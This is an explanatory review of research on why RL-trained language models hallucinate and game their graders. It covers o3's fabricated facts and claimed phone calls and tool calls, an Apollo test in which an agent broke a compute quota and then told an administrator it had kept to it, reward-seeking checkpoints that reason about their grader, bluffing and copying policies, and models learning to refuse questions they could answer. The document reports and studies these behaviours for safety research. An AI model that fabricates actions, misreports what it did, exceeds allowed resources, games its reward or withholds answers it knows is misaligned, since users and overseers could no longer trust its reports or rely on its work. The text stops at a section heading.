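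### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report on the two models, gives results for two sets of short factual questions. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions on varied subjects, and PersonQA has questions about people. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
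| SimpleQA | Correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also got more questions right. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that finding the cause would take more research. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

If both rates are shares of all the questions, the remainder is the share that got no definite answer. On PersonQA, that share fell from 37% for o1 to 8% for o3. Of the 29 percentage points of extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. On SimpleQA, the share fell from 9% to zero. So o3 seems to have attempted many questions that o1 left unanswered, and to have got most of them wrong. This reading can't be checked for PersonQA because OpenAI has not published the test. In a blog post, the software developer Willison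 (2025) notes the lack of detail about the test and doubts that the increase deserved the dozens of headlines it got.

The invented actions are stranger than the invented facts. Lambert's post in Interconnects mentions that the research group Transluce found o3 making up actions it claimed to have taken while working on tasks. One user who wanted to know where to get oatmeal reported that o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds. A gap in the model's knowledge is a poor explanation for these claims, because within a single reply, its real tool calls are part of the text it is working from.

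A model can also give a false account of something it really did. In an Apollo Research test described in the system card, an agent raised a computing quota from 100 to 500 credits, although its instructions forbade this. It then told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit.

### What Lambert suggested

Lambert wrote that o3's odd hallucinations could indicate that OpenAI had used LLM judges or other soft verifiers "in high volume and in addition to math/code correctness". Lambert separately guessed that the invented actions may have arisen because training rewarded successful tool calls and the grader sometimes mistook a fake call for a real one. After a few such rewards, the model would have learned to keep faking them. Lambert presented both ideas as possibilities and gave no evidence about how OpenAI had trained o3.

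The guess about tool calls doesn't depend on the grader being an LLM, because a simple program could make the same mistake if it searched the model's text for something that looked like a tool's output. Lambert points out that the system running the tools can always check whether an action took place, and that training could use this information.

Some of the experiments described earlier show that grading errors can teach a model to invent things. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing "python", the model wrote programs and made up their output. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models learned to score well with a judge by citing a usage policy that did not exist. Mahmoud and colleagues found that ratings for factual correctness fell during rubric training, even with a strong judge.

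But a few mistaken rewards may not be enough for a model to start exploiting a pattern. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, every exploited pattern had received at least 234 undeserved rewards before exploitation began. The "python" habit did not take hold when the verifier accepted it only half of the time.

OpenAI has disclosed little that would help to test either guess. The system card's training section mentions reinforcement learning on chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) and lists the data sources as the public internet, partner companies, users, and human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's announcement, which Lambert quotes, adds that reinforcement learning taught both models how and when to use tools. The card's training section doesn't say what graded the tasks, whether "I don't know" ever earned a reward, or whether the graders compared claimed tool calls with the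 logs. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quotes the card's list as evidence.

### Guessing pays even with a perfect grader

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a soft verifier. The paper comes from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, but it doesn't describe how OpenAI trained o3. It traces the first errors to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and appear too rarely for the model to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

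Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but pass-or-fail grading discourages it. Abstaining receives no reward, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might receive the full reward. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

GRPO turns this difference into an update that can favour guessing but never abstaining. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" in four of eight rollouts and guesses in the other four, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each. The four guesses then average +0.38, while the abstentions average −0.38. If no guess is right, all eight rollouts get zero reward, which produces no update.

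Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, which developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined grade answers pass or fail and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10. By their reading of its instructions, an honest "I don't know" might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6. They also note that giving a model a search tool, as o3 had, doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still score better than admitting ignorance when the search fails.

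In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of training with only an exact check. They trained four models on the DeepScaleR mathematics questions, using PPO and a rule that compared final answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Since all the questions in the standard runs had answers, that reply never earned a reward.

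To measure the effect, they had OpenAI's o3-mini edit mathematics problems to make them unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. They also used existing tests, including one with factual questions such as where all aliens are located. After standard training, all four models refused unanswerable questions much less often. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows percentages after standard training and after training with this mix.

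| Model | Refuses edited mathematics problems | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

An exact check was therefore enough to make models answer questions they should have refused. The remedy worked well on the three larger models but hardly at all on the smallest. It may also have made the models too cautious. The five tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics, so they can't show whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses factual questions it could answer. About 13% of o3-mini's edits to the problems also failed a manual check.

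These questions also differ from those in PersonQA, which have answers that the model may or may not have learned. Detecting that a problem lacks a number needed to solve it is a different skill from detecting gaps in learned facts, such as dates.

### When some wrong answers pass

The two explanations can work together. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns s. The model has a probability c of being right, and the grader has a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b. Answering earns c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a on average. If the grader is better than chance, this exceeds s when

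$$c > \frac{s - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With a perfect grader and an abstention reward of s = 0.5, answering earns more expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, the threshold falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. A model that is one-third sure should then answer, although it will be wrong two times out of three. Once the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, abstaining never earns more than answering. False negatives have the opposite effect. If the grader rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the threshold rises to about 71%, and the model should abstain on many questions it would probably answer correctly.

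Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving zero for "I don't know". The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers would lower the effective target from 75% to 64%, and from 90% to 86%, so a lenient grader weakens heavy deductions less than light ones.

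If a model gets no reward for abstaining, guessing is already the better choice at any level of confidence. False positives from the grader increase the expected reward for guessing, but they can change the model's best choice only when the developer has given it a reason to abstain.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring matters. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. From these rates, one can calculate the average score out of 100 under different rules:

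| Scoring rule | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining, perfect grader | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Half credit, perfect grader | 24.5 | 48.0 |
| Half credit, grader accepts 30% of wrong answers | 47.0 | 55.8 |
| Half credit, grader accepts 50% of wrong answers | 62.0 | 61.0 |

The model that made nearly three times as many errors scores higher when abstaining earns no credit. Half credit for abstaining puts the more cautious model ahead by 23.5 points, but this lead shrinks and eventually reverses as the grader becomes more lenient.

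These calculations assume that the grader accepts wrong answers at random. If it accepts precise inventions more often than vague ones, training would favour the precise ones.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function always rewards one claim without checking it. In one task, a model reads a Python function and its specification, then says whether the function is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b = 0.3. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. When the function is buggy, the model is therefore sure of a reward if it falsely answers "correct", but may fail to earn r if it honestly tries to show the bug.

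If a share p of the model's attempts succeed, an attempt earns pr on average. It should therefore beat the bluff when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Before reinforcement learning, p was 0.735 for a coding model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of it for 100 steps with different values of r, on equal numbers of buggy and correct functions:

| r | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy (%) | Correct functions called correct (%) |
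|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66 | 80 |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39 | 97 |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93 | 45 |

At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing earned only about 5% more reward than trying, yet the model completely stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, bug reporting also fell to zero by step 30 but then began to recover. The dip occurs because the training set also contains correct functions, and learning to answer "correct" for those carries over to the buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, learning to report bugs carries over to the correct functions, and the model calls many of them buggy. Raising the reward for honesty therefore helps only up to a point. Each row comes from a single training run, but a second small model behaved similarly.

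In their main experiments, the researchers trained a model on logic puzzles in which it had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They compared a real checker with what they call a lottery, which rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to their success rate before training. At a ratio of 0.95, both rewards slightly favoured bluffing at first. In all four runs with the checker, the model became less honest and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where it could bluff. In all four lottery runs, that share ended at 1% or less.

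The difference arose because the checker rewarded only attempts that worked, so the success rate of attempts rose from 77% to about 87%. At that rate, honesty earned more reward than bluffing. The paper's title refers to this race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs.

The models that ended up bluffing could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, it still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

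The same comparison applies to Lambert's fake tool calls. Suppose a real search leads to an accepted answer 60% of the time, and an invented account of a search passes 70% of the time. Training would favour inventing searches, even though the grader catches 30% of the inventions. If the model became better at searching, training could favour real searches instead. However, Bottman and Oblomkov did not test tool use, and their models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. They also designed the reward to favour bluffs, so their results don't show how often a real grader rewards them.

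### Paying for doubt and for evidence

The obvious remedy is to score abstaining above a wrong answer, but the right margin is hard to find. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward when λ was 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34.

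With a penalty of 0.59 or 1.9, the trained model abstained on at most 3% of the test problems. With a penalty of 2.9, it abstained on only 6%, because its accuracy had improved enough to make most answers worth the risk. With a penalty of 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only with about 90% confidence or more, so a model that judged each problem separately should have kept answering those problems.

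At the two lower penalties, the model made the opposite mistake, still answering most problems on which abstaining would have earned a higher reward. The calculation predicted whether the model would mostly answer or mostly abstain, but not which problems it would answer.

Moderate rewards did better in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), which reports that they significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Training a model on examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning also helped when the researchers did it carefully. Bottman and Oblomkov mention a study in which one penalty made the model abstain too often, but only temporarily, while a harsher one made it abstain on everything.

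Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can state how confident it is. One method that Bottman and Oblomkov describe adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness. A Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If q is the confidence, and y is 1 when the grader accepts the answer and 0 when it doesn't, a simple version of the reward is

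$$y - (q - y)^2$$

For a given answer, the model's average reward is highest when q equals the probability that the grader will accept the answer. With a perfect grader, this is the probability that the answer is right. If the grader also accepts 30% of wrong answers, a model that is right half the time gets the most reward by claiming 65% confidence, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Training would then teach the model to overstate its confidence, and a calibration check using the same grader would not detect the error.

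Giving the grader better evidence addresses the false positives directly, as the Wikipedia checks did in Wu and colleagues' biography experiments. In medicine, Wizwand's public leaderboard *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* lists two versions of the Baichuan-M3 model. The version with what the leaderboard calls fact-aware reinforcement learning has a refuted rate of 2.45, compared with 4.68 for the version without it, and a rate of uncertain claims of 2.07, compared with 3.64. The leaderboard doesn't show how many claims each version made, so some of the improvement could come from saying less, as happened in the biography experiments when the critic stopped learning.

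### Hallucination rates since o3

OpenAI's rates fell sharply with its next generation of models. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, GPT-5 combines a fast model with a deeper reasoning model for harder problems. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real users' requests, compares that reasoning model with older ones:

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major incorrect claim (%) | Correct claims per response |
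|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The reasoning model made almost as many correct claims per response as o3, so it didn't become more accurate merely by saying less. The results for o3 were also close to those for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were incorrect, but slightly more of its responses contained a major error. o3's problem with PersonQA may therefore have been mostly that it answered from memory when it should have abstained.

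Models released in 2026 still make up facts, and how often they do so depends heavily on the test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web version of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly on a hard multilingual test. The model answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% correctly on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important fields.

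OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly. In 86% of the remaining cases it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. The test's developer, Artificial Analysis, calls the 86% figure the hallucination rate. It isn't the share of the model's answers that were wrong, and it isn't comparable with o3's 33% on PersonQA.

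Anthropic's later system cards describe mixed progress. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, but Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, as o3 did relative to o1. Mythos 5.1's net accuracy score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's.

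### What would test the conjecture

Lambert's conjecture is plausible but unconfirmed. Controlled experiments show that judges can reward fabrications, but no public evidence shows that they did so during o3's training. For the factual errors, the guessing explanation has stronger support. It predicts the pattern seen on PersonQA of fewer non-answers and more answers, both right and wrong, and Shi and colleagues produced a similar loss of caution using only an exact check.

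It explains the invented actions less well, because claiming to have made a phone call doesn't make a final answer more likely to match a key. But checking only the final answer wouldn't discourage the claim either, so a model could keep a habit of inventing actions without ever being rewarded for it. If the habit grew, Lambert's guess about fake tool calls would explain why.

OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the share of o3's training tasks that LLM judges graded, the reward for abstaining, and the evidence graders had about tool use. PersonQA hallucination rates for checkpoints saved during training would be more informative. If the rate had already risen when only exact checks were in use, judges couldn't have caused that rise. If it jumped when judged tasks were added, that would support the conjecture, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

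Other researchers could run the comparison by training four copies of an open model on the same factual questions, one for each combination of grader (an exact check or a judge without reference answers) and credit for abstaining (none or half). An independent grader would then count wrong answers and abstentions. If the two copies trained without abstention credit guessed equally often, the missing credit would be enough to explain their guessing. If half credit reduced guessing under the exact check but not under the judge, the judge's false positives would be the likely cause of the continued guessing.

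To study invented actions, the researchers would train one policy with a grader that reads the tool logs and another with a grader that reads only the model's account of what it did. They would then count the actions each policy claims to have taken that do not appear in the logs.

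## Losses that average scores do not show

Rewarding "I don't know" discourages guessing, but it can also teach a policy to say "I don't know" when it could answer correctly, if the grader wrongly rejects its correct answers. If most of those rejections fall on one kind of question, the policy can learn to stop answering all questions of that kind while its average scores barely change. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, produced this effect and traced it to twelve grader verdicts.

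### A model that stopped naming capitals

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and an abstention 0.5. A standard run trained a model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public collections, then tested it on about 750 others. The graders across 814 runs included the answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that were given no reference answer.

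Each open judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and its policies learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted only 35% of the answers. A judge that strict has to reject many correct answers, however good it is. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a smaller share A, it rejects at least

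$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the correct ones. One of the three collections, PopQA, covers both famous and obscure subjects, but the researchers used only the questions with the most popular ones. Llama was right 83% of the time on the PopQA training questions, so the judge had to reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of its correct answers. The judge's scores determined only which ones.

For Llama, the Qwen judge's threshold ended up at about 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low to pass. Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

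The researchers then tested the policy on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the 65. It no longer named the capital of Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire, but it still answered for Kazakhstan. Training hadn't erased the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

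With three other judges at the same strictness, Llama refused to answer 89% to 94% of the questions about former states whose capitals it had known. Qwen refused 53% to 82% across the four judges. Strictness alone explains some of these refusals. When the answer key rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the policies abstained as often overall as they did with the judges, Llama refused 50% of these questions and Qwen refused 19%.

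### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

To show that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, the researchers needed graders that differed only in those verdicts. They recorded the training questions on which the Mistral judge had rejected a correct answer, and built a fixed grader that repeated those rejections without running the judge. They then made four versions of this grader, which rejected none, four, eight or all twelve of the correct former-state answers.

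| Former-state answers rejected in training | Known former-state capitals Llama refuses (%) | Known former-state capitals Qwen refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 of 12 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 of 12 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 of 12 | 97 | 76 |

Refusal rates for present-day capitals stayed between 1% and 6% throughout. Each figure averages only two runs, and one of the Llama runs with no former-state rejections still lost 54% of the category, so the strict grader does some damage even without those rejections. The result was clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. In three runs per condition, Llama refused 5% of the capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

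When a grader rejects eleven of twelve correct answers, abstaining is the better choice, because a correct answer earns about 0.08 on average and an abstention earns 0.5. With four rejections, correct answers earned 0.67 on average, so the same calculation doesn't explain why Llama still abstained on most of the category. The strict grader also rejected more than half of Llama's correct answers overall, so the policy probably already tended to abstain, and a few examples were enough to determine where it did so.

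The trained policy's refusals also differed more between former and present-day states than its judge's rejections did. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

These results limit the earlier finding that false negatives tied to a visible feature do little lasting harm. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy could avoid rejection by leaving out a LaTeX marker. But it can't change which country a question is about, so it can avoid these rejections only by not answering.

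### Why the usual measures missed the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions asked for former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and a small change in abstention elsewhere can hide the extra refusals. In the lenient version of the twelve-verdict test, the policies that had lost the category abstained on 6% of the test questions, while those that had kept it abstained on 8%. Average reward was 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale for the policies that had lost the category, a larger gap than the researchers had expected, but refusing the 11 capitals accounts for at most about 0.7 of those points. A developer who saw only the averages would have no reason to check capitals.

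The strict judges mostly changed which questions the policies abstained on, rather than how often they abstained. Policies trained with these judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. Some runs looked like improvements. When the researchers set the Qwen and Mistral judges to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama's wrong answers fell from 17% or 18% of test questions to 6%, and its average reward hardly changed. But with these judges, Llama also stopped naming 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it knew.

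Reporting results by category helps only if someone has chosen the right categories. PopQA labels its questions by type. Among the ten types the researchers compared for Llama, the judges rejected the smallest share of confident, correct training answers on questions about capitals, at 18%. Most of those questions concerned familiar countries. On new capital questions, which were mostly about obscure places and former territories, the policies refused 87% of the answers Llama had been sure of. A developer who checked the judges by question type would have considered capitals the safest. Yue and Vance found the problem by looking at the rejected answers, and only then wrote their test of 335 states.

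They found a second category in a similar way. On new questions asking which country a place is in, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to give 83% of the answers the model had been sure of, compared with 42% for those trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. For Llama, the vote rejected ten of the twelve former-state answers, and the trained policy refused 95% of the capitals. Yet overall the vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, so it would have scored higher on a standard accuracy test.

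An exact check can also cause refusals, but these are easier to notice because they show up clearly in the abstention rate. On NQ-open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, the check rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match the answer key. These errors were spread over all kinds of question. Llama ended up abstaining on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to everything.

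The experiments cover only short factual answers. The researchers also looked for a similar pattern in longer responses to harmless requests from ten categories, but they did no training because two judges' rejections weren't concentrated in any category. It is still unknown whether a judge could make a policy stop answering one kind of medical or legal question. Three smaller models showed the same spread of refusals, but more weakly.

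### What the policies did not learn from their graders

Grader errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. One test used a grader whose mistakes had no pattern a model could learn. It converted each pair of question and wrong answer into an arbitrary number, and accepted the answer if the number fell within a fixed 35% of the range. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, because the policies had memorized which ones earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

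Policies trained on correct verdicts from the answer key also showed little sign of having learned which of their own answers to trust. The researchers compared them with the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained on those where its answers agreed least, with the overall abstention rate matched. The policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

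The average could have hidden facts learned on some questions and lost on others, so the researchers also tracked each question individually. Even when the grader had no outside information, training made a few wrong answers right and a few right answers wrong. After subtracting that effect, training with the three informed graders added a net 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions. The gains were small because a reward can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and learning one country's capital doesn't teach the model another's.

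This finding applies to recalled facts, not to skills. In the arithmetic experiments, training with a perfect verifier made the policies far more accurate on new sums, because one method works for every sum. The form of an answer also carries over to new questions. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The finding also depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy.

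### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a policy may not need a knowledgeable grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance propose building the answer key from the model's own answers before training. The model answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 of those answers agree, that answer is treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. This method requires 24,000 short answers in all and no labels, while a judge has to grade up to 30,720 answers in a single run.

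Across six combinations of model and question set, policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, well within the margin of error. They refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the capitals of former states that they had known. In one combination, the method scored 3.4 points lower because Qwen was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, so training rewarded more wrong answers than right ones. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs labelled questions to discover the problem, and even 100 of them give only a rough estimate of the right cut-off. Sonnet and the judge with the reference answer also did better than the model's own vote, by 2.0 and 3.1 points, and their policies kept all the capitals.

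Other research raises concerns about longer training. Gupta and Joshi describe methods that use the majority answer in each group of rollouts as the answer key and recalculate it as the policy changes. This can work well on small sets of problems, and it raised one model's AIME 2024 score from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority. But the policy can also raise its reward by giving the same answer more often, whether or not it is right. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. One study with larger training sets found that every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even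 in the most stable settings.

The proposed method has two protections that these runs lacked or only partly had. The key is fixed before training, so the policy can't change it by becoming more uniform, and a fairly strong penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. None of the method's 18 main runs collapsed, but they lasted only 120 steps, too short to rule out a later collapse. Fixing a self-generated reward also doesn't always make it safe. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy exploited a frozen measure of the model's own certainty after about 100 steps. The evidence supports using the model's own vote in short training runs that teach it when to abstain, but doesn't support using the vote as a general replacement for a verifier.

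Majority-answer training can also cause losses that average scores do not show. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 30%, for an average of 45%. If training changes those rates to 100% and 0%, the average rises to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. In a study of three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems during training and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

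### Retrieval systems that copied their sources

In the capitals experiments, asking about former states revealed the damage. A failure can also go unnoticed because the failed answers score highly. This can happen with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. Developers often score these answers for faithfulness, meaning how well the passages support them. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, describes how RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures faithfulness. A language model lists the claims in the answer and calculates what percentage follow from the passages. An answer copied from a passage can therefore score close to 100% even if it doesn't address the question.

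Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained policies with GRPO and a related algorithm. No judge took part in training. The rewards were easily computed measures of word overlap that stood in for the criteria language-model judges score. The policies learned to copy their source text. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to an average of 0.21, counting only answers the policy itself stated. Among twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge without reference answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

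Rewarding faithfulness directly can have the same effect. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies trained on faithfulness rewards exploit those rewards by copying, and that penalizing copying only moves the policies to other shortcuts. Nagori also found that penalizing bad formatting, a common safeguard, could backfire. The copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when the system only cleaned up the text.

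Missing scores made the averages even less reliable. RAGAS returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. For example, a tool might score only 65 of 100 answers, with an average of 0.95. If the other 35 deserved zero, the average for all 100 would be about 0.62, but a report that left out the unscored answers would show 0.95.

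Copying did not always reduce accuracy. When a policy stated its answer before copying from the source, the answer was usually still right, and the copied text was only clutter. Faithfulness scores can't distinguish this from copying that replaces the answer, because the source supports the copied claims equally in both cases.

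## Whether models learn to aim at the grader

A policy can exploit its grader without representing that a grader exists. Training taught models to answer "{" or to stop naming the capitals of former states just by making rewarded text more likely. But a model could also infer what its grader rewards and act on that inference, which researchers call reward-seeking. Such a model might cheat in situations where no trick has ever earned it a reward.

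Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward-seeking from reward hacking. The motorboat that circled for points hacked its reward but had no concept of reward. A coding model does both if it writes the expected test results into its program because it predicts a higher score. If it avoids that shortcut only because a grader would probably catch it, it is reward-seeking but not hacking. A model that simply solves the task does neither. An outside observer cannot tell these last two models apart.

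A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is aiming at the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a checkpoint from an o3 training run. A user asked it for a random odd number, but stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and returned 4. OpenAI has also published cases in which an internal model considered what training might reinforce and asked for an output to be left out of training or given a negative reward.

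A model's reasoning doesn't always show when it is aiming at the grader, though. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They altered these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, because a capable model may disbelieve claims put in its prompt or recognize that it is being tested.

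Suppose the documents claim that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about an invented EU law that required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

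The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is the share of programs that use feature f, G is the grader's preference and D is the other party's. If the two copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of programs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers also compared log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)).

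The documents described only what each party rewards, not how AI models behave, because a model might imitate behaviour it read about. Work at Anthropic shows that fictional documents about whether Claude hacks its rewards can raise or lower hacking.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

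### What happened during o3's training

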